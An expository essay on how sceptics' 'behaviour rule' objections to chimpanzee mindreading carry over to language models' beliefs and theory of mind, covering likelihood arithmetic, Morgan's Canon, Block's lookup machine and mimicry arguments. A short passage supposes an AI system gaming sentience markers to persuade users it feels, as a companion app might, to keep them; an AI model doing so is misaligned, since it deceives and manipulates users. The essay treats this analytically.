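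In a commentary published with Halina's paper, Robert Lurz replies with one definite rule, that chimpanzees expect a dominant to go for food in its line of sight. Suppose the subordinates in the food-competition experiment of 2000 did not understand what the dominant could see. If they were using its line of sight instead, they would still have chosen the food behind the barrier, and the experiment would not have revealed that they lacked this understanding. If they were using neither, the experiment would probably have counted against both hypotheses. Lurz concludes that it tested the two hypotheses equally severely. The 5% figure doesn't help Halina here because it applies only if the barrier has no effect. If chimpanzees follow the line-of-sight rule, the barrier makes a positive result very likely.

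Lurz also argues that behaviour rules sometimes make predictions that could turn out false. By his count, the 2000 experiment refuted five such rules, including the suggestion that the dominant simply intimidated the subordinate. Halina replies that chimpanzees could connect countless cues with countless actions. She doubts that anyone would have predicted these particular results from the line-of-sight rule without already having the mindreading hypothesis in mind. Another philosopher, Mike Dacey, objects that the general mindreading hypothesis is just as vague, since it leaves open which mental states an animal recognises and how it responds to them.

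Both criticisms are fair when applied to the general hypotheses. A successful experiment supports neither "chimpanzees follow some rule or other" nor "chimpanzees recognise some mental state or other". The narrower hypotheses about seeing and line of sight are both specific enough to be refuted, but the experiment of 2000 couldn't distinguish between them, because any result that refuted one would also have refuted the other.

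Kristin Andrews, in another commentary, compares the experiments to a medical test that detects a disease reliably but also gives many healthy people a positive result. A negative result from such a test is good evidence of health, but a positive one is poor evidence of disease. Nobody knows how often animals that cannot read minds would pass a mindreading test. To find out, researchers would need animals they already knew to lack the ability. Andrews adds that defenders of mindreading explain away failures too. For example, those who think infants read minds still hold that view even though infants fail the verbal false-belief task.

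Halina accepts that a rival explanation weakens the evidence if it has support beyond the disputed result. Early critics of the 2000 experiment suggested that the dominant might have moved towards the food it could see and scared the subordinate off. Researchers already knew how subordinates respond to dominants, so they had to take this suggestion seriously. By contrast, Heyes suggested that an opaque barrier in a raven experiment might have removed a cue that helped the birds remember where food was. Halina objects that Heyes cites no study showing that barriers affect ravens' memory this way. Sceptics about language models can also look for independent support, because some simple rules show up in models' behaviour on other tasks.

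Lurz thinks the line-of-sight rule meets this requirement. Other experiments support part of his explanation, since they found that chimpanzees follow the gaze of people and other chimpanzees to distant objects and use it to find hidden food. But a chimpanzee that understood seeing would also need to follow lines of sight, so these experiments don't show that chimpanzees lack that understanding.

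### Comparing probabilities

We can make the comparison more exact with what Elliott Sober (2018), in *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading*, calls the law of likelihood. Under this law, evidence favours one hypothesis over another exactly when the evidence is more probable if the first is true than if the second is. The objection's fifth premise is therefore false whenever a rule could produce a result but makes it less probable than the mental hypothesis does. The premise is right about the comparison when both make the result equally probable.

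Suppose an animal takes five new tests. The probability that it passes each test is 0.9 on the mental hypothesis and 0.5 on a rule that the sceptic fixed in advance. Each pass therefore favours the mental hypothesis by a factor of 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8. If the results are independent under each hypothesis, five passes favour it by a factor of 1.8⁵, about 19. If the animal passes all five, someone who had thought the rule ten times as probable as the mental hypothesis should now think the mental hypothesis almost twice as probable as the rule.

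Each failure counts heavily in the other direction, multiplying the ratio by 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2. With four passes and one failure, the ratio is about 2 instead of 19. With three passes and two failures, the results favour the rule by about 4 to 1.

Now suppose the sceptic waits for the five passes and then describes a rule on which the animal was certain to pass every test. The results have a probability of 1 on this rule and 0.59 on the mental hypothesis, so the law of likelihood favours the rule. But the sceptic could have written a perfect rule for any of the 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns of passes and failures. If one of these 32 rules is correct and nothing favoured any of them beforehand, the rule that predicts five passes had a 1 in 32 chance of being the correct one. Together, the 32 rules therefore gave five passes a probability of about 0.03, the same as the rule in the first example,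 and the ratio is again about 19 in favour of the mental hypothesis.

The calculation changes if the sceptic had good reason beforehand to expect the rule that predicts five passes. Suppose earlier research had given that rule an even chance of being correct. The rules taken together would then give five passes a probability of 0.5. The ratio would be only 0.59 ÷ 0.5, about 1.2, so the tests would barely favour the mental hypothesis. This illustrates Halina's point about independent support. What matters is whether there was a reason to expect the rule apart from these results, regardless of when someone first wrote it down.

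A sceptic can accept this arithmetic but reject the figure of 0.5. In the food-competition experiments, the line-of-sight rule predicts whatever the seeing hypothesis predicts, so its figure for each test should also be 0.9. The ratio is then 1, however many tests are run. Povinelli and Vonk argued that more experiments of the same type would not help in this kind of situation.

The combined ratio of 19 also depends on the tests being independent. Suppose all five tests use barriers, and an animal that doesn't understand seeing might like to eat behind something. If it passes the first test for this reason, it will probably pass the other four too. The combined ratio could then be closer to 1.8 than to 19, so five varied tests give stronger evidence than five versions of the same test.

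To separate the line-of-sight rule from an understanding of seeing, researchers need a case where the two predict different behaviour. Lurz points out that we miss some things in our line of sight, such as dust, glass doors and white dots on a white background. A piece of white food could be placed so that it lies against a white wall from the dominant's side but against a dark one from the subordinate's. A subordinate that went only by lines of sight would avoid the food, while one that understood seeing might take it, realising that the dominant had missed it. If subordinates took the food, a sceptic could add a clause about contrast to the rule, but would then need some reason, apart from this result, to think that chimpanzees have such a rule.

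### One inner state or many separate rules

The defenders argue that one idea is simpler than a long list of links. To assess this argument, we need to count the links. In the 1990s, the psychologist Andrew Whiten described mindreading in terms of an intervening variable, an inner state that depends on several cues and influences several responses.

Suppose four cues can indicate that a dominant animal knows about a piece of food: it watched someone hide the food, is looking at it now, heard it drop, or has just come from the hiding place. A subordinate can respond in three ways, by waiting, choosing another piece or approaching out of sight. If the subordinate has a separate rule linking each cue to each response, it needs 4 × 3 = 12 links. If all four cues lead to one inner state, and that state leads to all three responses, it needs only 4 + 3 = 7.

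Positing an inner state reduces the number of links in an explanation only when there are enough different cues and responses. With two cues and two responses, an inner state and direct rules both need four links. With one cue and one response, an inner state needs two links, while a direct rule needs one. Defenders who say an inner state unifies the data and sceptics who consider it an unnecessary step can therefore both be right about simplicity, because they are thinking of different sets of data.

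The two arrangements also lead to different predictions about learning. Suppose the subordinate discovers that dominants can see through a certain kind of mesh. It would need to learn three new links if it has separate rules, one for each response, but only one if it has a single inner state, in which case all three responses should change together.

Sober proposes another way to tell the arrangements apart. If one cue leads to two responses by separate routes, then once we know the cue, one response gives us no further information about the other. If both responses depend on a shared inner state that varies from trial to trial, they should remain correlated when the cue stays the same. Suppose the state is present in half of the trials, and the animal makes each response with probability 0.9 when it is present and 0.5 when it is absent. The animal then makes each response in 70% of all trials,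 but it makes the second in about 76% of the trials where it makes the first. With separate routes, that figure would stay at 70%. Researchers would need many trials to detect such a small difference.

Sober proposes an experiment that combines two by Alicia Melis, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello. In one, chimpanzees stealing food from a human competitor preferred an opaque tunnel to a transparent one, and in the other they preferred a quiet trapdoor to a noisy one. Sober would give the same animals both choices close together. If a chimpanzee thinks about whether the competitor will notice it, it should be more likely to choose the quiet trapdoor when it has chosen the opaque tunnel. He expects no such correlation in a chimpanzee that has one rule about tunnels and another about noise.

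Andrews (2016), in *Snipping or Editing?*, replies that a chimpanzee could connect the two choices without thinking about minds. It might have a general category of being detected, formed from past occasions when others responded to the sight or sound of it. Detection doesn't require a mind, since litmus paper detects acid. Lurz's line of sight likewise groups many cases that a mindreader would describe as seeing, so the sceptic's chimpanzee can also have one inner state and seven links. Anxiety could explain the correlation even more simply. A chimpanzee that is more anxious about losing food on some days may choose both the opaque tunnel and the quiet trapdoor on those days.

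The same reply applies to an argument from statistics. A model with more adjustable parameters can fit past data better, but it may predict new data worse because it has also fitted chance variation. The Akaike Information Criterion corrects for this. In effect, it takes the natural logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version of a model gives the data, and subtracts one for each parameter. If each link counts as a parameter, 12 separate rules lose five more points than one inner state does, so they score higher only if they make the data more than e⁵ (about 150) times as probable. But if the sceptic's chimpanzee also has a single inner state, its model loses as many points as the mindreader's, and the argument favours neither.

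Hayley Clatterbuck (2015), in *Chimpanzee Mindreading and the Value of Parsimonious Mental Models*, agrees that Sober's argument does not answer Povinelli's objection. She applies the statistical idea to the chimpanzee instead of the scientist. A chimpanzee also has to predict new events from past ones, and she argues that a mindreading model of others could give it an advantage. This would help explain why mindreading might evolve, but it would not establish that chimpanzees evolved it, particularly if a category such as line of sight gives much the same advantage.

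The remaining dispute is about what the inner state represents. On a generous view, which Andrews attributes to Whiten, any state that organises cues and responses in this way is enough for mindreading. She finds a similar concession in Penn and Povinelli's 2007 paper, where they accept that an animal would be representing a mental state if it grouped different-looking behaviours together because the same mental state causes them. On a stricter view, the animal must also represent that state as mental. Andrews doubts that behaviour could ever show this. She suggests that in some cases, knowing how certain patterns of behaviour are connected is the same as knowing about a mental state.

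We can ask how much of the role of knowledge an inner state plays, rather than accepting any inner state or demanding proof of a mental concept. What a dominant knows lasts after the food is out of view, goes out of date when someone moves the food, and leads to different actions depending on what the dominant wants. If a subordinate's inner state followed all of these changes, "what the dominant knows" would be a much better description of it than "the dominant detected something". The food-competition experiments provide some evidence about the first two features but very little about the third.

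### Morgan's Canon

In a third commentary on Halina's paper, the philosopher Irina Mikhalevich argues that Halina has missed the sceptics' main reason. Sceptics think the simpler explanation, rather than just any rival, is the default, so an experiment has to rule it out before anyone accepts the more complex one. On this view, the behaviour-rule hypothesis doesn't need to pass any severe tests of its own.

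This attitude goes back to C. Lloyd Morgan, a British scientist who wanted to make the study of animal minds more rigorous. Under his principle, which psychologists call Morgan's Canon, researchers should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if they can explain it by a lower one. Its best-known form dates from 1894, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

Devin Curry (2023), in *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief*, describes how Morgan used it. George Romanes, another early student of animal minds, had claimed that dogs have a general idea of things being good to eat. Morgan replied that a dog only needs to recognise particular things as good to eat. He allowed that dogs might be able to think about edibility in general, but knew of no evidence that they could. Morgan was choosing between two mental abilities, so both explanations give the dog a mind.

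Later readers broadened the Canon into the principle of parsimony, that we should prefer the simplest explanation. One writer had equated the two as early as 1896, according to the Encyclopedia of Animal Cognition and Behavior's *Morgan's canon* (2019). In 1938 the behaviourist B. F. Skinner credited Morgan's "law of parsimony" with removing mental states from the explanation of animal behaviour. Yet Morgan had warned that a simple explanation need not be true. He noticed that the explanation we reach most easily is often that an animal thinks or feels as a person would, for example that a dog avoids our eyes because it feels guilty.

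Curry reads the Canon as a demand to consider other fair explanations before settling on the mental one. He compares it to a Quaker gun, a log that soldiers set up to look like a cannon. It harms nobody, but it makes an advancing enemy think twice. Read this way, the Canon is sensible advice, but it doesn't justify rejecting mindreading just because someone has thought of a behaviour rule.

The stronger version needs a way to rank explanations by simplicity, and different measures give different rankings. If we count abilities, it is simpler to suppose that chimpanzees read only behaviour than that they also read minds. But humans and chimpanzees share a fairly recent ancestor, so if both read minds, the ability may have had to evolve only once. The primatologist Frans de Waal uses this kind of argument in favour of human-like explanations. Sober accepts the weaker conclusion that chimpanzees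 are more likely to have a trait if humans have it, though the probability could still be low. In *How to Study Animal Minds*, Andrews reports Sober's view that the data do not yet allow simplicity to favour either side.

Simplicity has one clear use here. Sober points out that a claim A can never be less probable than the combined claim A and B. Let A be that chimpanzees read behaviour and B that they read minds. If we have evidence for A and none for B, we can safely assert A and stay silent about B. But the claim that chimpanzees read behaviour and do not read minds is also a combined claim, A and not-B, so it needs evidence for not-B. The argument therefore supports suspending judgement about mindreading rather than denying it.

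A preference for simple explanations can also distort the evidence that researchers collect. Mikhalevich argues that scientists put more effort into developing simple models, which makes those models look more successful than complex ones. *Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealisation* proposes that researchers should use simplicity to think of hypotheses but not to choose between them. The philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick would replace the Canon with a rule against accepting any explanation, higher or lower, when the evidence gives no reason to prefer it to another.

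### The choice of null hypothesis

Sceptics sometimes defend their default by calling it the null hypothesis. In an experiment, the null hypothesis is usually that the factor under study makes no difference, and researchers keep it unless the results would be improbable enough if it were true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* argues that this special treatment does not extend to hypotheses about how an animal thinks. In the tunnel experiment, the null hypothesis is that chimpanzees choose the opaque and transparent tunnels equally often. The seeing hypothesis and the line-of-sight rule both predict that they do not, so neither is the null hypothesis, and rejecting the null hypothesis gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

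Andrews and Huss, in *Assumptions in animal cognition research*, examine a related argument about errors. Psychology students learn that a Type I error, rejecting a true null hypothesis, is worse than a Type II error, failing to reject a false one. If the null hypothesis is that chimpanzees do not read minds, then wrongly crediting them with mindreading seems worse than failing to recognise it.

Andrews and Huss reply that failing to reject a hypothesis is different from accepting it. A researcher who fails to find mindreading in chimpanzees and draws no conclusion has not said anything false. But if chimpanzees do read minds, a researcher who concludes that they don't is as wrong as one who makes the opposite mistake. Some sceptics do make such negative claims. In 2008 Penn, Povinelli and a colleague wrote that only humans had evolved the ability to reinterpret the world in terms of abstract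 relations.

The sceptic can avoid this criticism by suspending judgement. But a defender of mindreading could also suspend judgement about the opposite hypothesis, so suspending judgement does not make "no mindreading" the natural starting point. Textbooks sometimes advise researchers to choose the duller hypothesis as the null. Andrews and Huss note that people disagree about which hypothesis is duller, since some would be amazed if chimpanzees could read minds and others would be amazed if our closest relatives could not.

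### The human standard

A test of animal mindreading also depends on an idea of what humans do. The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that people judge animals by an exaggerated picture of human intelligence, a mistake he calls anthropofabulation. Humans rely on cues such as where a rival is facing, but someone who imagines that they work out what others believe by careful reasoning about their minds might refuse to credit a chimpanzee with mindreading because it uses the same cues. As Halina remarks, nobody who credits animals with mindreading thinks that they are telepathic, so we should expect a mindreading animal to use observable cues.

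Buckner's point rules out standards that humans could not meet. If a behaviour rule could explain a person's success on a test just as well as a chimpanzee's, the test cannot show that people read minds and chimpanzees do not. A sceptic can accept this and still doubt that passing the test shows that chimpanzees read minds. Humans may also use simple rules in such tests, and show their understanding of minds elsewhere, for example when they explain why someone made a mistake.

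Researchers can avoid some of this trouble by comparing animals' behaviour with what people actually do, including their mistakes. The psychologist Alex Taylor and colleagues call this signature testing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Many processes can produce a correct answer, but fewer also produce the same errors, limits and biases. Penn and Povinelli, though sceptical, also expected to learn most from the pattern of an animal's successes and failures across conditions. If chimpanzees and people found the same cases hard, and the line-of-sight rule predicted that those cases would be easy, that would be evidence against the rule. Evidence for the rule would be chimpanzees failing only where lines of sight were misleading.

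## What a simpler rule would be in a language model

Sceptics about chimpanzee mindreading assume that chimpanzees have beliefs. Language Log's *Povinelli et al. on "Reinterpretation"* (2024) quotes a 2000 essay in which Povinelli, Jesse Bering and Steve Giambrone distinguish "first-order" states, such as beliefs and desires, from "second-order" thoughts about those states. They argue that first-order states alone can produce very complex social behaviour, including deception. The post proposes a similar analysis for AI.

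The analysis of mindreading in animals carries over fairly directly to language models. When a model answers that David thinks the wine is in the garage, a sceptic can ask whether it represents what David believes or only responds to some cue in the story. The analysis is harder to apply to the model's own beliefs. A rule such as "avoid food that a dominant has faced" counts against mindreading because the chimpanzee could follow it by representing something other than the dominant's mental state. But a sceptic who denies that a model believes Austin is the capital of Texas cannot credit it with some other belief instead, and has to describe a process that would produce the answer "Austin" and argue that this process does not amount to believing that Austin is the capital.

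### The objection to a model's own beliefs

We can restate the objection for this purpose.

1. The evidence that a model has a certain belief is that it responds as a believer would.
2. A process that the sceptic can describe without mentioning belief would produce the same responses.
3. There is some reason, apart from these responses, to think that the model works by this process.
4. A model that works by this process does not thereby have the belief.
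5. The process explains the responses at least as well as the belief does.
6. The responses therefore do little to show that the model has the belief.

Premise 3 is the demand for independent support that Halina made of sceptics about animals. Premises 4 and 5 adapt two conditions that *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) sets for a debunking explanation. The explanation must compete with the mental one, so that accepting either means rejecting the other, and it must be the better of the two. Because the conclusion here is weaker, the debunking explanation only has to be at least as good as the mental one.

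Premise 4 is the hardest to defend. A neuroscientist could in principle explain why a person says "Austin" entirely in terms of neurons, but few people would conclude that the person doesn't believe the answer. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that anyone who uses a description of a model's mechanism to rule out mental states must either accept the same argument against human minds or explain why it applies only to models.

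### Four explanations of a right answer

Sceptics commonly explain a model's right answers in one of four ways: the model has stored the answer, it responds to a cue in the wording, it only predicts the next token, or it is playing a character. These explanations do not all compete with the same claim, and one hardly competes with any.

A network that has memorised the story about the wine and its solution can reply "garage" without using anything about David, so a stored answer is a real alternative explanation to mindreading. Memorisation is a much weaker objection to the claim that the model believes Austin is the capital of Texas, because people memorise capitals too, and they ordinarily show what they believe by recalling them. According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), memorisation is compatible with representation if representing something only means carrying information about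 it, but may rule out representation if that requires a richer model of the world. The same paper describes a network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as the hours do on a clock. The network first memorised sums, then developed a general method, and finally lost the memorised sums. A model that relied on stored answers at one point in its training may therefore work differently later.

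Another serious alternative to belief is that the model is responding to a cue in the wording. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon about to operate on his son says, "This boy is my son." The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Grzankowski and colleagues report that language models gave this answer even to versions in which the mother was the parent who died. The familiar wording probably triggered the familiar solution. People make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. We can learn from such an error how the system reached that answer, but a system that takes a shortcut on one question may still reason on another.

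The claim that a model only predicts the next token describes what developers trained it to do in pretraining, but not what it learned in order to do it. A network could complete the sentence "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" by memorising it, by spotting a pattern of words or by drawing the inference. The claim fits all three, so it doesn't help us predict which new problems the model will get wrong. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, compare it to calling humans "next-child producers" because natural selection favoured leaving descendants. They accept that evolution may have offered a richer environment than text does. That would be a reason to doubt that prediction produces minds, but it wouldn't show that a predictor cannot have one.

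A model playing a confused tourist might say that the capital of Texas is Dallas. That answer gives the tourist's view, so role-play is an alternative to the claim that the model itself believes it. But role-play does not compete with mindreading as an explanation. To stay in character, the model should also have the tourist look for the state capitol in Dallas and be puzzled not to find it. To do this, it needs some way of keeping the tourist's beliefs apart from the facts, whether by representing them or by a cruder method.

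### Four ways to answer the story about the wine

A model could answer "garage" by following any of several rules, some much more general than others. Three changes to the story help tell these rules apart. In the first, David takes his drink from the fridge before he puts the wine in the garage, so the story mentions the fridge first. In the second, he stays and watches Marta move the wine. In the third, Marta phones him while he is out and tells him the wine is now in the fridge.

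| How the model answers | Original story | Fridge mentioned first | David watches the move | Marta phones David |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Correct answer* | *garage* | *garage* | *fridge* | *fridge* |
| Recalls a memorised passage | garage | nothing stored | nothing stored | nothing stored |
| Names the first place mentioned | garage | fridge | garage | garage |
| Names the place where David last saw the wine | garage | garage | fridge | garage |
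| Tracks what David has seen and been told | garage | garage | fridge | fridge |

In practice, memorisation is rarely as strict as in the table. A model that has stored the passage might still succeed if the name David were changed to Priya. Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that success on such a minor variation may still count as contamination, and that a substantially different scenario is a better test. They admit that nobody has a clear account of how different the scenario must be.

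Some sceptics therefore propose that models use a looser lookup, which groups similar inputs together. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, illustrates this with a program that translates English words into French by comparing pairs of letters. The word "kitty" is new to the program, but it shares more letter pairs with "kitten" than with "cat", so the program outputs *chaton*. Yetman argues that such a program still uses representations, because its groups represent features of the input. That seems right, but a group based on letter pairs, or on the usual phrasing of false-belief stories, represents nothing about David.

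Naming the first place mentioned is a plain behaviour rule, and the objection applies to it in full.

The rule about where David last saw the wine is the one Perner and Ruffman proposed for infants. An infant could apply it by watching which way a person faces. A language model is told only that David goes out for snacks, and has to work out that he missed what happened in the kitchen. A model that does this reliably, however his absence is described, is using a fact about how people get information. Its ability is still narrow, because the rule gives the wrong answer if David learns where the wine is from a phone call or a note.

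A language model could use a state that tracks what David has seen and been told for more than filling in the last word of the story. It could also use that state to answer questions about where he will go, what he will tell a guest who asks for wine, whether an empty shelf in the garage will surprise him, and what Marta could say to save him the walk. Each of these answers would change if the phone call changed the state.

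Yetman offers four conditions that are together enough for an inner state to represent something. The state carries information about the thing, the system can use that information, using it makes the system's behaviour towards that thing robust, and the state is part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Information here has its mathematical meaning:

information = H(belief) − H(belief given the state)

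H measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose that in half the stories David believes the wine is in the garage, and in the other half he believes it is in the fridge, so H(belief) is 1 bit. If a state in the network matches his belief in 90% of each kind of story, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.47 bits, and the state carries about 0.53 bits of information about his belief. A state that recorded only which place came first in the story would carry none, provided the order varied independently of his belief. But a network can contain information that it never uses. To check the other conditions, researchers have to change the state and see whether the answers change to match.

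If a model has a state that meets these conditions for what David believes, calling it a rule is no longer an objection, because "rule" then describes how the model represents his belief. A person who keeps track of what a friend has seen and heard, and uses this to predict what the friend will do, could also be said to follow a rule.

A sceptic can reasonably reply that the state records only the information David has received, not what he concludes from it. Suppose Marta tells David on the phone that the wine is in the fridge, but he thinks she is joking and still believes it is in the garage. A model that tracked only the information he received would answer "fridge" when asked where David thinks the wine is. By this point the two sides agree that the model has an inner state concerning David, but disagree about which one.

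### Block's lookup machine

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) imagines an extreme case of the stored-answer explanation. Programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour and keep those in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the user replies, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. Its side of the conversation would be as sensible as Aunt Bertha's, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

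Block concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour, so no pattern of behaviour, actual or possible, is enough by itself to make a system intelligent. On his view, a machine that only looked up its replies could not be intelligent. He does not require the process to resemble a human one, so Martians whose minds worked very differently from ours could still be intelligent.

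Such a machine would be absurdly large. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words. An hour's conversation might contain 100 of them, so there would be (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the size doesn't matter, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one imaginable counterexample is enough to refute a claim of that kind.

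The computer scientist Stuart Shieber worked out how long a conversation a physically possible table could cover. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, assumes that speech carries about 5 bits per word at 200 words a minute, or 16.7 bits per second. The longest conversation is then:

seconds = log₂(bits of storage) ÷ 16.7

Even a store the size of the universe, with one bit in every Planck volume (a unit vastly smaller than an atom), would hold about 2⁶¹⁰ bits, enough for 37 seconds of talk. A universe ten times as wide would add just over half a second, because each further second of talk makes the table about 100,000 times larger. Signals also take time to cross the store, which lowers the limit to 27 seconds. A store with a radius of one mile and a more realistic storage density would run out in under six seconds.

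Block and Shieber can both be right. Block shows that good conversation does not guarantee intelligence as a matter of definition, while Shieber shows that a few minutes of it is overwhelming evidence against a complete table. Evidence is what we need to judge an actual machine. A real language model is also far smaller than Shieber's tables. *The Mimicry Trap* (Gilestro, 2026) compares Llama 3.1 70B's 140 gigabytes with a training text of perhaps 4 to 15 terabytes. The model is 30 to 100 times smaller than the text, so it cannot have stored all of it, though it can have memorised many individual passages.

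Block also described a more practical machine, with a fairly small number of stored conversations and a bag of tricks like those of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If a user typed that her father was afraid of everybody, ELIZA might ask what else came to mind when she thought of her father. The machine would not need to be perfect, since people are often inattentive or repetitive in conversation too. Shieber's calculation does not rule out this mixture of memory and shortcuts, and this is the version of the objection that a defender of language models has to answer.

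Researchers can test whether a model relies on stored pairs of questions and answers by giving it problems whose answers it cannot have stored. Yetman describes a small network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. The researchers left a quarter of the possible lines of play out of its training, then tested it on games that included them. It still made legal moves 99.98% of the time, compared with 99.99% for a network trained on everything. In another study, a model saw sixty numerical colour codes with their names and had to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three guesses 34% of the time. The researchers then rotated the colour space, which gave every code a new name but kept the relations between colours the same. The model scored 36% on this version, but only 13% when the names were shuffled randomly. Stored pairs cannot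 easily explain these results, although neither task involves anyone's beliefs.

### How models differ from animals as subjects

For a chimpanzee, the sceptic has to find a source for the behaviour rule in the animal's past encounters or its evolution. This is easier for a language model, because its training text contains false-belief stories, articles explaining the answers, and many novels in which people act on mistakes. Povinelli and Vonk wanted a test whose cue the subject had never encountered in connection with behaviour, and such a cue is very hard to find for a language model. However, the same text is also a good source for learning what beliefs do, since writers constantly explain actions by what people think. Grzankowski and colleagues add that posttraining may encourage a model to represent people's mental states, because it rewards replies that people are likely to prefer.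 The training text therefore makes both a behaviour rule and a real ability to reason about beliefs more likely than they would be in an animal raised without language.

Models also lack the shared ancestry that de Waal's argument from humans to apes depends on. An essay in the magazine Asterisk notes that octopuses and bees share more evolutionary heritage with us than language models do. A model that gives the answer a human would give may have reached it in a quite different way.

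For the same reason, a model's failure on a test made for humans may be weak evidence that it lacks the ability being tested. Gibbons' hands are badly suited to picking things up off the ground, and gibbons seemed unable to use tools until researchers hung the tools from branches. Early language models often miscounted the "r"s in "strawberry". They received the word as a few tokens, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", and had no direct access to the letters. Asterisk compares hanging up the gibbons' tools to the instruction "Let's think step by step", which helped GPT-3, a 2020 model, with arithmetic problems it otherwise got wrong.

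Large experiments are much easier to run on a model than on animals. The ape experiments used a few dozen animals at most, and the animals could learn as they went along. A researcher can give a model ten thousand stories that differ by one word, each in a new conversation, and nothing the model reads in one will affect the next. The researcher can therefore check dozens of behaviour rules at once. But the experiment still has only one subject, because all the answers come from one set of weights, so the results show a great deal about that model and very little about others.

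The largest advantage is that researchers can examine a model's internal activity, which offers a way round Povinelli's logical problem. Anyone who has the model's weights can record this activity while the model reads about David, look for a state that matches his belief, alter that state and run the story again. They can therefore distinguish two processes that give the same answers. For most commercial models, only the developer can do this. Even with the weights, a researcher has to decide whether the state represents David's belief or something that usually goes with it, such as the last place he saw the wine.

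Researchers also have to watch for cues they may give by accident. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, was reading the questioner's face. Asterisk suggests that this danger may be greater with language models, because developers train them to please users and the models are good at picking up what users expect. A question such as "Where does David *think* the wine is?" may hint that the obvious answer is wrong.

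### Imitation

In another of Block's examples, a man named Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once, copying each one's moves in his game against the other. His brilliant play is no evidence that he is good at chess, because it only reflects his opponents' skill. Many sceptics likewise see language models as echoes of the people who wrote the training text.

In *To Understand AI Sentience, First Understand it in Animals*, Birch and Andrews (2024) call a version of this worry the gaming problem. Scientists look for sentience, the capacity to feel, in animals by collecting behavioural and physiological markers of it. In Built In's *Testing for Sentience in AI*, Birch asks whether an AI system that showed all the markers would do so because it was sentient or because it had learned to persuade us that it was. A system could benefit from seeming sentient even if it wasn't. A companion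 app, for instance, might keep its users longer if they thought it had feelings.

The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, explain why imitation makes evidence unreliable. Monarch butterflies are toxic, and predators learn to avoid their wing pattern. Viceroy butterflies evolved a similar pattern because it keeps the same predators away, so the pattern is good evidence of poison in a monarch but not in a viceroy. Their main subject is consciousness, but they apply this argument to knowledge too. When a person writes that Sacramento is the capital of California, that is a reliable sign that they know it. A model produces the sentence because pretraining selected for matching human text. If people had written something different, the model would have too, even if Sacramento were still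 the capital.

A person who learned the capitals from a faulty atlas would also repeat its mistakes. But someone reading an atlas normally wants the truth, whereas pretraining rewards matching the text whether or not it is true. Posttraining narrows this difference when it rewards correct answers, and Schwitzgebel and Pober accept that it makes models less pure mimics. They also accept that a mimic may have the real feature. For example, viceroys would be toxic if the easiest way to grow a monarch's wings were to produce its poison. On their view, someone who thinks a mimic has the feature must either give a separate argument for it or show that the behaviour requires it.

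Grzankowski and colleagues think that training on people's descriptions of their experiences plausibly explains why a model produces such descriptions, without assuming that the model has experiences. For mindreading, though, it may be possible to show that the behaviour requires the ability. A model cannot copy the answer to an unfamiliar story, because nobody has written one, so it needs some way of working the answer out. The possibility of imitation therefore weakens the evidence from self-reports and well-known tests most, and the evidence from success on really new problems least.

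Gilestro, a neurobiologist, warns that suspicion of imitation can become immune to evidence. In what he calls the mimicry trap, people decide in advance that a certain kind of being cannot have an ability, then dismiss as imitation behaviour that they would count as evidence of the ability in anyone else. One of his examples is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in eighteenth-century Boston whose poetry was so accomplished that eighteen prominent citizens examined her to establish that she had written it. Thomas Jefferson still denied that she was a poet. His verdict did not depend on her poems, so no poem could have changed it. Gilestro stresses that he is comparing only the form of the reasoning.

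Gilestro asks sceptics about AI to say what would change their minds. They must choose a test that someone could run, choose it before the results come in, and also accept it as evidence when a human or an animal passes. He applies the same standard to contamination. He accepts searching the training data and writing new problems as proper precautions, but argues that dismissing every success because the model learned from examples would mean dismissing human students' successes too.

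By this standard, Schwitzgebel and Pober avoid the trap, because they say what kind of argument would answer their doubt. They conclude only that humanlike output fails to show that models are conscious, not that models lack consciousness. Gilestro also leaves room for sceptics who think that meaning requires perception and action, provided they say what evidence would bear on this. He argues that models are intelligent in the sense of achieving goals flexibly in many environments, but leaves open whether high scores on false-belief tasks amount to having a theory of mind. Showing that a sceptic's claim is unfalsifiable removes a bad reason for denying that models have beliefs, but gives no reason to think that they do.

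In the story about the wine, a sceptic could meet Gilestro's demands by proposing in advance that the model names the place where the character last saw the object. The sceptic would have to abandon this explanation if the model reliably answered "fridge" when Marta phoned David about the wine and "garage" when she phoned about the snacks.

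## Experiments on whether language models track what others know and believe

### The early dispute

In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in language models as a by-product of their training. For the 2024 version of his study, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new false-belief tasks, so that the models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do, according to the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026).

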